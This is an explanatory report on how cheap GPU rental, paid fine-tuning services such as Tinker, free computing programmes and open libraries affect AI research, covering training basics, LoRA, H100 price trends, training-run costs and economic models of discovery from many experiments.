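# Cheap access to computing for training neural networks, and its effect on AI progress

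## What it takes to train a neural network, and what is in dispute

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The largest networks are trained on many thousands of specialised chips in the data centres of a few companies, but almost anyone can run smaller training jobs. Individuals can rent the same kinds of chip by the hour, send work to paid training services such as Tinker, apply to programmes that offer free computing, and start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People disagree about whether this access speeds up progress in AI or mostly lets more people use what a few laboratories have already worked out.

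### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a training set-up by its four components: an architecture (the formula that combines inputs with parameters to produce an output), a dataset, a loss (a number that scores how bad the outputs are) and a rule for changing the parameters. The usual rule is some form of gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. The computer then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

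new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or single character) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) summarises a complete example in about 200 lines of code, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in February 2026. The network has 4,192 parameters and trains on a list of 32,000 names, one letter at a time. There are 27 possible tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens. Large language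 models go through the same training loop but can have a trillion parameters or more.

A network can lower its loss by memorising its examples, so experimenters hold some data back and measure the loss on that. This validation loss is the most common measure for comparing training methods, but it can be misleading. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages, because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, but doesn't necessarily give a more capable model.

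Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, which is why the choice of chip matters so much. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers. When n is 4,096, that is about 137 billion operations on 50 million numbers, or about 2,700 operations for each number moved to or from memory. A chip can therefore keep many multipliers working in parallel. Google's TPUs are designed to do this. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as a unit specialised in matrix multiplication next to a stack of fast memory. One TPU v5p can perform about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed it would finish the multiplication above in 0.3 milliseconds. GPUs, sold mainly by Nvidia, began as graphics chips and are more flexible, but *How to Think About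 GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes modern ones similarly, as many matrix-multiplying cores attached to fast memory.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. A model starts from random parameters and learns from a large general dataset, which for today's leading language models means tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset or a particular task. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. This takes a lot of memory because the chips must hold the parameters, a gradient for each one, and the running averages that the update rule uses. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

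Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix of weights W fixed and training a small correction to it, so that the model uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the experimenter chooses. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model is identical to the original. (In practice a constant also scales BA.)

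A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 each, or 131,072 together, which is less than one per cent of the original. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They developed the technique at Microsoft, with a very large budget and one of the largest models of the day to test on. It has done more than any other technique to bring fine-tuning within reach of small budgets.

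Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets the two methods learned equally well. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information such training carries. Some 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, yield 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 correction to an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them in. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices, and earlier work had found the same in settings that resemble pretraining. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and so has a stake in the result, though it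 also reports limits that count against its own product. Models with equal scores may still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure.

The limit at pretraining matters most for discovery. Someone who can pay only for LoRA fine-tuning can still try new data, tasks and reward schemes on an existing model. But testing a new architecture or pretraining method requires training a model from scratch, which they can afford only at small scale.

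### Why the field relies on trial and error

Nobody can calculate in advance what most changes to a training recipe will do, the way engineers can calculate how a bridge will carry a load. Even Simon and colleagues, who believe that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, write that current methods came "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

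Intuition is a poor substitute for experiment. Hugging Face gives the example of arXiv, the online archive of scientific papers. Adding arXiv papers to the training data can make small models worse, even though the papers are full of knowledge, probably because the papers are specialised and share a narrow academic style. Researchers test a change like this by training one model with it and one without it and comparing the two, an experiment they call an ablation.

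Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations while developing SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. The final training run took 276,480 GPU-hours, and the ablations, together with a restart and some debugging, took another 161,280. A modest budget could cover one standard ablation, which used about a thousandth as many GPU-hours as the final run, but not the whole set.

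### What an experiment needs besides chips

Training a neural network takes data, code and skill. Hugging Face considers data selection and cleaning by far the strongest influence on how a language model turns out, ahead of the architectural choices that attract more attention. Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, has 93,000 lines of code in its core and is hard for beginners, while TorchTitan, a newer one, has about 7,000. Skill matters because small decisions can spoil a run without producing an error message. For example, LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and Thinking Machines warns in its documentation that people often carry the old rate over by mistake. This skill takes time to build, and Hugging Face expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

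The experimenter also needs a way to tell a real gain from noise. Training starts from random parameters and takes its data in random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so changing only the seed changes the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that its comparisons between recipes had treated this variation as zero. Repeating an identical LoRA run with different seeds produced a spread about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

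*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model. If a new method lowers the loss by 0.02, two runs with it and two without are enough for the difference to exceed two standard errors. If it lowers the loss by 0.005, the experimenter needs about twenty runs of each. Benchmark scores can be noisier still. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that chance alone can move accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical academic scale, while many papers at that scale base their claims on gains of about 2 points.

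Cheap computing helps because researchers can afford to repeat training runs. Even companies rarely do this at large scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated training of large models with different seeds as too expensive and instead estimates the noise from the last stretch of a single run.

Repeating an experiment does not fix an unfair comparison, however. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares eleven optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Several were reputed to be much faster than AdamW, the standard choice. Much of that advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned every optimizer with equal care, and at 1.2 billion parameters even the best was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Many lightly checked experiments can therefore produce many false discoveries, which take compute to weed out.

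### Discovery, diffusion and the other possible effects

Discovery here means finding a new method that improves results, and diffusion means the spread, adaptation and refinement of known methods. The border is not sharp, since a refinement may contain a small discovery, but discovery improves the best achievable result, while diffusion brings more people closer to it. Claims that cheap access "accelerates AI" often fail to distinguish these two effects from each other and from three more, each of which could occur without the others.

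| Possible effect of wider access | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| More experimenters | Counts of people and groups training models before and after access widens |
| More variety in what they try | Measures of how far experiments differ from each other and from what large laboratories already do |
| Faster discovery | New methods that came from people who previously lacked the compute, and that survive independent tests |
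| Faster diffusion | The delay between a method's publication and its reproduction, adaptation or use elsewhere |
| More skilled people | Records of where those who build models professionally learned to do it |

If ten thousand people fine-tune the same open model with the same script, many more people have trained a model, but they make hardly any new discoveries. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher with a single multi-GPU machine reproduced the main stages of modern fine-tuning in weeks, working mainly from the SmolLM3 recipe. This is good evidence that the ability to train models is spreading and that one person's skill grew, but it is not evidence about whether wider access leads to discoveries.

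People who expect wider access to produce discoveries argue that theory is too weak to predict which changes will work, so more competent trials should find more improvements. A few laboratories may also try similar ideas. Hugging Face notes that Qwen's first models started from the architecture of Llama, and Kimi K2 from that of DeepSeek-V3. This is sensible engineering for each team, but it leaves many alternatives untried. Outsiders have different problems to solve and less to lose from a strange idea, and a tight budget gives them a reason to look for efficiency. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that academics short of resources have often come up with ideas that later worked at scale. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes algorithms in general as the work of "many small artisans who watch and copy each other", although the copying he describes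 supports the sceptics' case equally well.

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. Cheap GPUs let more people try out ideas, but this may not make research more varied, because the chips still favour the same ideas.

Sceptics argue that progress comes from scale. The essayist Gwern gives the strong form, the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple networks and learning algorithms become ever more intelligent as computing power grows. Karpathy gave a milder version in a comment reproduced by the programmer Willison (2024). He said that around 2011 the field lacked ideas and he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, but that after GPT-3 better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being. On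 this view, small experiments may be unable to detect what matters. The academic-scale models that Allen-Zhu tested did no better than chance on the simplest two-step reasoning problems, so they could not show which architecture reasons better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that some improvements mainly benefit those with large amounts of compute, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that confirming an idea at scale may take far more compute than finding it. Newcomers also have good reason to copy proven recipes, which usually work better than original ones.

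Industry's dominance supports this case less strongly than it first appears to. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. These figures count finished models, and a company's model may use methods that began elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement is about how well cheap experiments predict the results of expensive ones. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the final model. If that holds generally, outsiders can rule out many ideas and suggest promising ones, but the large laboratories must still determine what works at their scale. It also matters whether those laboratories are short of ideas or short of the compute to test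 them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established". It puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands. Even a small fraction of the people who can now rent a GPU would be a large addition to that number, provided that what they can test is worth knowing.

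## What access costs: rented chips, paid training services, free computing and open libraries

People without suitable hardware usually rent GPUs by the hour. They can rent from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft), from neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) or through marketplaces that list many small providers. Prices are usually compared by the hourly rate for one Nvidia H100. In 2026, IntuitionLabs found rates ranging from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 at hyperscalers.

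### H100 prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, has tracked GPU rental prices since 2023. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, its composite index combines posted prices from across the market with surveys of contract prices and gives hyperscalers extra weight. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. One-year customers commit in advance and typically prepay a quarter of the cost. The ranges below cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collected.

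| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
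| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite index fell by more than half between late 2023 and October 2025. One-year contracts started lower and fell less, from about $3 to $1.70. The one-year price then rose almost 40%, to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work at lower cost. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, open-weight models and image and video generation. Memory chips had also become so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rental deals, which gives it access to unpublished prices but also a commercial interest in the market.

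The composite index hardly moved while contract prices were rising. Providers usually fix their on-demand price and change it only occasionally, so when demand grows, the available machines are rented out first and the price rises later, if at all. In early 2026 there was almost nothing left to rent, even though posted prices were about the same as six months before.

In mid-October 2026, the advertised price of renting an H100 was nearly 30% higher than the price in completed rentals. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large deals and adjusts extreme values. The median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers and counts each listing once, even if nobody rents at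 that price. A newcomer who takes the first offer will probably pay closer to the advertised rate, and one who shops around can do better. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives the list prices of one provider, Massed Compute, on 8 October: $2.73 for an H100, from $1.35 for the older A100 and $0.97 for the smaller L40S.

The most recent figure is slightly higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's "implied" rental price at $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1% in a week. The article does not explain how it derives that price, so part of the increase since October may come from measuring the price differently.

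There were also signs that supply was about to ease. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for Blackwell chips and that Anthropic was returning chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some AI developers had committed to more servers than they could use.

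Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that GPU rents rose during 2026 while cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed down the price per token of finished models. Using AI therefore became cheaper that year, but training it did not.

### What a sold-out market means for small users

Most individuals cannot afford the contract prices in the table. Providers commonly rent H100s in machines of eight, called nodes. One node for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs about $165,000, with about $41,000 due in advance. A student who needs 20 hours of computing has to rent on demand, and the capacity available is often whatever the provider has not sold on longer terms.

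That market had sold out by February 2026. Customers kept their on-demand machines because they might not get them back if they gave them up. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes. Some renters were subdividing their clusters and subletting the parts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some businesses were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure future capacity, so long commitments did not guarantee a discount.

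For a small experiment, availability matters much more than price. The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 adds 87 cents to a ten-minute run on eight H100s. An experimenter who can't find eight H100s has to abandon the experiment or use slower chips and wait longer. Either way, it is harder to compare results with other people's, because many report training times on a standard eight-H100 node.

The shortage may have eased by the autumn. In October there were enough rentals to support a transaction index, and 34 providers were advertising H100s. But advertised machines may not have been available, and SemiAnalysis' on-demand series ends in April, when the market was still sold out.

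### What a training run costs

The cost of the chips is the number of GPUs, times the hours, times the hourly rate. The table below uses $2.74 throughout.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on eight H100s | 1.33 | $3.65 |
| 45 minutes on eight H100s | 6 | $16.44 |
| One standard ablation for SmolLM3 | about 300 | about $820 |
| SmolLM3's final run | 276,480 | about $758,000 |
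| DeepSeek-V3's reported training | 2,788,000 | about $7.6 million |

Parameter Golf, an open training contest for which OpenAI gave out computing credits, has a time limit of ten minutes on eight H100s. In 2024, 45 minutes on the same hardware was enough to pretrain a model comparable to the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters.

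The largest omission from the cost of the two short runs is the work before and after them. The provider starts charging when the machine starts, so if installing software and downloading data takes 20 minutes, the ten-minute run costs $10.96 instead of $3.65. Prices also vary by seller. At Google Cloud's on-demand rate of $88.49 an hour for eight H100s, the 45-minute run costs about $66. An hour of a researcher's time can easily cost more than renting the chips.

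Failed runs affect the total cost more than any of this, because most ideas do not work and the experimenter still pays to test them. Testing fifty ideas with one 45-minute run each costs about $820, as much as a single SmolLM3 ablation. Promising runs then need repeating. Confirming an improvement of 0.005 in the loss can take about 40 runs, which would cost $658. A modest programme of small pretraining experiments therefore costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, far more than $3.65, though many people in rich countries could pay that.

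Hugging Face published how much computing SmolLM3 took beyond the final training run. At this rate, ablations and debugging added about $442,000, or 58%, to the cost of the final run, excluding salaries.

DeepSeek has not published an equivalent figure. In its technical report, it priced the 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and ablations. Many commentators nevertheless quoted the total as the cost of developing the model. The GPU-hours were also on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the $7.6 million figure is a conversion to a common price, not a budget. An outsider could not expect to repeat the result with $7.6 million, because most of the knowledge behind the training method came from experiments that the sum omits.

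### How Tinker works

Renting a node still leaves the user to install the software, divide the model among the GPUs and recover from hardware faults. Tinker removes that work. Thinking Machines opened it to everyone in December 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The user writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the program sends instructions to the company's cluster over the internet. The documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, lists four main functions. In reinforcement learning, a typical loop uses them as follows:

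1. `sample` sends a batch of prompts to the model and returns its answers. The user's program then scores the answers, for example by checking whether the mathematics is right.
2. `forward_backward` runs the scored answers through the model, computes the loss and works out the gradient. The parameters do not change yet.
3. `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the trainable parameters.
4. `save_state` stores the parameters and the optimizer's running averages, so that training can resume later. The user chooses how often to call it.

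The program then loads the updated parameters into the machines that produce the answers, and the loop starts again. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples is simpler, because there are no answers to generate or score. If a GPU fails during a request, Thinking Machines restores the work on another while the user's program waits.

LoRA makes it practical for many customers to share the machines. Since it leaves the original weights fixed, one copy of a large model can serve every customer, and each needs only a small set of added matrices. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes a pool of machines that works in repeated "clock cycles", computing gradients and updates for several customers' LoRA models together in each cycle. A customer who sends small batches or pauses to think doesn't leave chips idle, and pays only for the computing used.

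Sharing also has drawbacks, since a small batch takes as long as a large one and the wait depends on how busy the system is. Each training step takes three cycles if the program waits for the gradient before requesting the update, but only one if it sends both requests together.

### What Tinker costs

The company charges by the token, with separate rates for reading prompts, generating answers and training. These are some of the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*:

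| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Generating, per million tokens | Training, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $1.005 | $0.737 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.84 | $0.737 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | $3.60 | $4.98 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $25.00 | $32.00 |

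GPT-OSS-120B costs the same to train as a model with about a thirtieth of its parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the company prices such models based on the parameters in use.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. One pass through these 10 million tokens costs $4.40 on Qwen3-8B and $320 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Reinforcement learning is more expensive because the model must generate its own training data. With 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and 1,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 320 million tokens and then trains on them. That costs about $333 on Qwen3-8B and about $18,000 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, not counting the prompts. Models that reason at length can easily use ten times as many tokens per attempt, and the price rises in proportion.

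Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. Huynh writes for Beam, which sells GPU computing and so competes with Tinker, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. LoRA training takes about four operations per parameter per token, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the user's code achieves a fifth of that, the job takes 160 seconds and costs 12 cents at $2.74 an hour. Tinker charges 44 cents for the same job, and the gap would be wider if the user's code were more efficient.

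However, the rented GPU is cheaper only if it is kept busy. Even if Tinker costs four times as much for the same work, it is cheaper for someone whose rented GPU would sit idle more than three-quarters of the time, as it might while a beginner debugs code. For very large models, renting GPUs is hardly an option, because at one byte per parameter the weights of Kimi-K3.1-Pro alone would fill 35 H100s, and training needs more memory on top of that.

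Thinking Machines has also announced free credits of $250 for each student in a university class that uses Tinker, and research grants that start at $5,000. A student's credit covers 56 of the $4.40 fine-tuning runs above, but it is too small for a $333 reinforcement-learning run. The smallest research grant covers 15 of the reinforcement-learning runs. Early recipients included classes at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and a Stanford laboratory that adapts models to chemistry.

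### What Tinker users can and cannot change

Users control the data, the tasks, the scoring and the loss function, and they can download the weights they have trained. They can't pretrain a model, alter its architecture or train all of its parameters. The documented update step takes settings for Adam, a standard optimizer, so testing a new optimizer would probably require other hardware. Users are also limited to the models the company offers. In June 2026 the company retired six models from the Llama 3 family, which it had used in its own tests of LoRA. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on one of those six now has to run it elsewhere.

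Researchers can still develop new methods within these limits. Most of the 15 projects on the product page adapt an open model to a particular job, such as filtering financial news or searching company documents, but three involve new training methods. One is Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, which researchers at MIT prototyped partly on Tinker. It uses expert demonstrations to guide a model as it learns from its own answers. In a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70.6% accuracy with this method and 63.2% with standard fine-tuning. The model's average score on earlier skills stayed at about 65% with the new method but fell to 56% with standard fine-tuning.

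Thinking Machines chose these examples to sell the service, so three in 15 is not an estimate of the share of users who develop methods. The examples do show that paid fine-tuning can support some discovery of new methods as well as the spread of existing ones, though the discoveries are limited to methods that apply after pretraining. An engineer at Mantic, a forecasting company, says that experiments which used to take weeks now give results within a day. This is a customer's testimonial, but it suggests a benefit that comparing hourly rates would miss.

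### Free computing

Google runs the three best-known free programmes, including Colab and Kaggle. Colab lets anyone with a Google account write and run Python in a web browser, and its free version usually offers a T4, a small Nvidia GPU from 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Sessions can last up to 12 hours, but Google doesn't guarantee a GPU or a fixed allowance, and it changes the limits with demand. Kaggle, a site for data science contests, is more predictable. Its standard allowance has been about 30 GPU-hours a week on a machine that can have two T4s, plus a separate allowance for TPUs.

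A T4 performs about 65 trillion operations a second at peak speed, roughly a fifteenth of an H100's rate. Thirty hours on two T4s therefore equal about four H100-hours, which would cost $11 at $2.74 an hour. The 45-minute pretraining run in the cost table would use up about a week and a half of this allowance, and in practice more, because the T4 lacks features that make newer chips efficient. LoRA suits these machines much better. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill the T4's memory at the usual two bytes each. If the software compresses them to half a byte each, they take only about 4 gigabytes, which leaves room to train the added matrices.

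TPU Research Cloud can support far larger projects than Colab. Researchers apply to use Google's TPUs, drawn from a pool of more than 1,000 devices, according to Google. Google expects them to share their results as papers, code or blog posts, and they may still have to pay for storage and other cloud services. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used the programme to pretrain GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model that it released in 2021. Unlike Tinker, the programme lets people train new architectures from scratch. But applicants need a project and enough skill to run it, and their access ends after a set period. The US National AI Research Resource, a government programme, also allocates computing by application.

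Free computing comes as small allowances open to almost anyone and large grants that Google or a government awards to a few. The small allowances are enough to learn on and to fine-tune small models. Experiments with pretraining methods need a grant or a few hundred dollars.

### What open libraries do

Cheap chips would be of little use to most people if they had to program the chips directly. PyTorch, a free library that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017, handles the two hardest parts, which are running the arithmetic on the GPU and calculating the gradient.

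A network with one parameter, w, shows how the gradient calculation works. Its output is wx, where x is the input, and its loss is (wx − t)², where t is the right answer. With w = 3, x = 2 and t = 5, the output is 6 and the loss is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − t)x, which is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves w to 2.6. The output is then 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.04.

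Anyone who knows calculus can derive that slope, but a modern network chains together thousands of operations with billions of parameters. PyTorch records each operation as the program computes the loss, then works backward through the record, applying the chain rule to each one. The user writes only the formula for the output and the loss. One line of code then computes every slope, and another updates every parameter. Tinker's `forward_backward` and `optim_step` carry out the same steps on remote machines. Before such libraries became common, researchers often derived the slopes by hand and had to derive them again when they changed the architecture.

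Transformers, a free library from Hugging Face, saves work at a later stage. It includes code for hundreds of model architectures and can download and load a model's published weights in a few lines of code. Its training program groups data into batches, saves checkpoints and runs on multiple GPUs, and a companion library adds LoRA. A beginner with a prepared dataset can fine-tune a model in an afternoon by adapting a published example.

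These libraries help both discovery and diffusion, but they help diffusion more. PyTorch can compute gradients for almost any formula that a user builds from its operations, so an unusual architecture is quick to try on a small scale. Making it run as fast as the popular architectures is much harder, because specialists have spent years refining the GPU code for those. A new idea may look slow only because nobody has written such code for it. Adapting a well-known model requires none of this work, which is one reason so many newcomers start there. The libraries also can't detect a poorly chosen learning rate or an unfair comparison.

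A study of PyTorch's governance, which belongs with the natural experiments, offers some evidence on how control of a shared tool affects its use.

### Registered users and experimenters

Google said in May 2023 that more than 7 million people used Colab, and Kaggle passed 15 million registered accounts later that year. Both figures are old, and neither shows how many people train neural networks. Many Colab users are learning Python or drawing charts, and a Kaggle account may belong to someone who downloaded one dataset years ago.

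Contest participation is a stricter measure than the number of accounts. Santander's 2019 contest to predict customer transactions, one of Kaggle's most popular, attracted nearly 9,000 teams. That is well under a thousandth of the accounts Kaggle later reported, although a team can have several members and different contests attract different people. Many of these teams relied not on neural networks but on decision trees, an older technique that often works better on tables of data. Download counts are no more helpful, because automated systems repeatedly install PyTorch and Transformers.

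A useful count would include only people who had changed something about how a model trains and measured the result, and would cover several years so that any rise could be compared with the fall in prices. None of these companies appears to publish such a count. Millions of people could run a small training experiment, but the number who do is unknown and could be 1% of that or less.

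## Economic theory: when more experimenters find more

If cheap computing raises the number of training experiments tenfold, the best method anyone finds will probably improve, but the improvement could be large or almost nothing. Its size depends on how much ideas differ in quality, how many people try the same ones, how well they recognise a good result, and how far skill can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists have simple models of each of these factors. Most come from the study of whole economies or other industries, so they are more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating the size of the improvement.

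### The best of many trials

Suppose each experiment tests an idea drawn at random. Nobody knows how good an idea is until somebody tests it, and only the best idea so far matters, because everyone can use it. The table shows the average quality of the best idea under two assumptions about how quality varies.

| Independent trials | Normal distribution: standard deviations above the average idea | Pareto distribution with exponent 2: multiple of the worst possible idea |
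|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56.1 |

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), an idea at least six standard deviations above average is more than a million times rarer than one at least three above. Going from 10 trials to 100 therefore improves the best result by 0.97 standard deviations on average, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 improves it by only 0.61.

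A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. With an exponent of 2, ideas at least twice as good are only four times as rare, and running ten times as many trials roughly triples the best result, regardless of how many trials came before. A higher exponent makes the tail thinner, and with an exponent of 5, ten times as many trials improve the best result by about 58%.

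In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves that the shape of the distribution's tail affects the size of improvements but not how often they happen. After K independent trials, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 therefore produces about 2.3 new records on average, the same as going from 10 to 100. Each new record is likely to be a large improvement if the tail is heavy, while the improvements keep shrinking if it is thin.

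The dispute over access therefore depends heavily on the tail. Someone who believes the tail is thin can accept that outsiders are competent, original and careful, and still expect little gain from having ten times as many of them. Nobody has measured the tail for AI research as a whole, though the returns to successive submissions in open training contests give some indication.

New methods are often combinations of old ones, which could support the optimists' case even if the tail is thin. Twenty changes to a training recipe, each either included or left out, make about a million different recipes. Jones shows that if researchers can evaluate every combination of a set of ingredients, and the set grows exponentially, even a thin tail gives exponential progress. In that model the flow of valuable new ideas rises, while in the older heavy-tailed model it stays constant. Jones takes the substantial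 rise in patents and academic publications as evidence for the thin-tailed version, although these counts can also rise because people patent and publish more readily. But testing every combination is too expensive for neural networks. At $16.44 for a 45-minute run on eight H100s, a million recipes would cost more than $16 million.

People learn from one experiment before planning the next, so real experiments are not independent draws. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well people and AI systems design experiments, notes that more time on the same hardware allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A thousand people who each run one experiment on the same day are like the bigger cluster, because they complete only one round. One person who runs a hundred experiments over a year can complete many rounds, and may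 learn more than the table suggests.

### Duplication

If 100 people each choose one of 100 ideas at random, they will try only about 63 different ideas, because some people will choose the same one. If they all choose from the same 20 popular ideas, they will try at most 20, so at least 80 of the experiments will be repeats.

Charles Jones's growth model allows for this. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use a version in which, leaving out one detail,

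new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Ten times the effort produces ten times as many new ideas if λ is 1, but only about three times as many if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams call this loss "stepping on toes". The duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent.

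The example of 100 people shows where λ might come from. When 100 people choose from 100 ideas, adding 1% more people raises the number of distinct ideas tried by about 0.58%, so λ is about 0.58. It would be 0.95 with 10 people and 100 ideas, and 0.03 with 100 people and 20 ideas. λ therefore depends heavily on whether newcomers spread out. 100 people could cover all 100 ideas if they could see what others had already tried. But they can't see the unpublished work of frontier laboratories, so some of what they discover may already be in use there.

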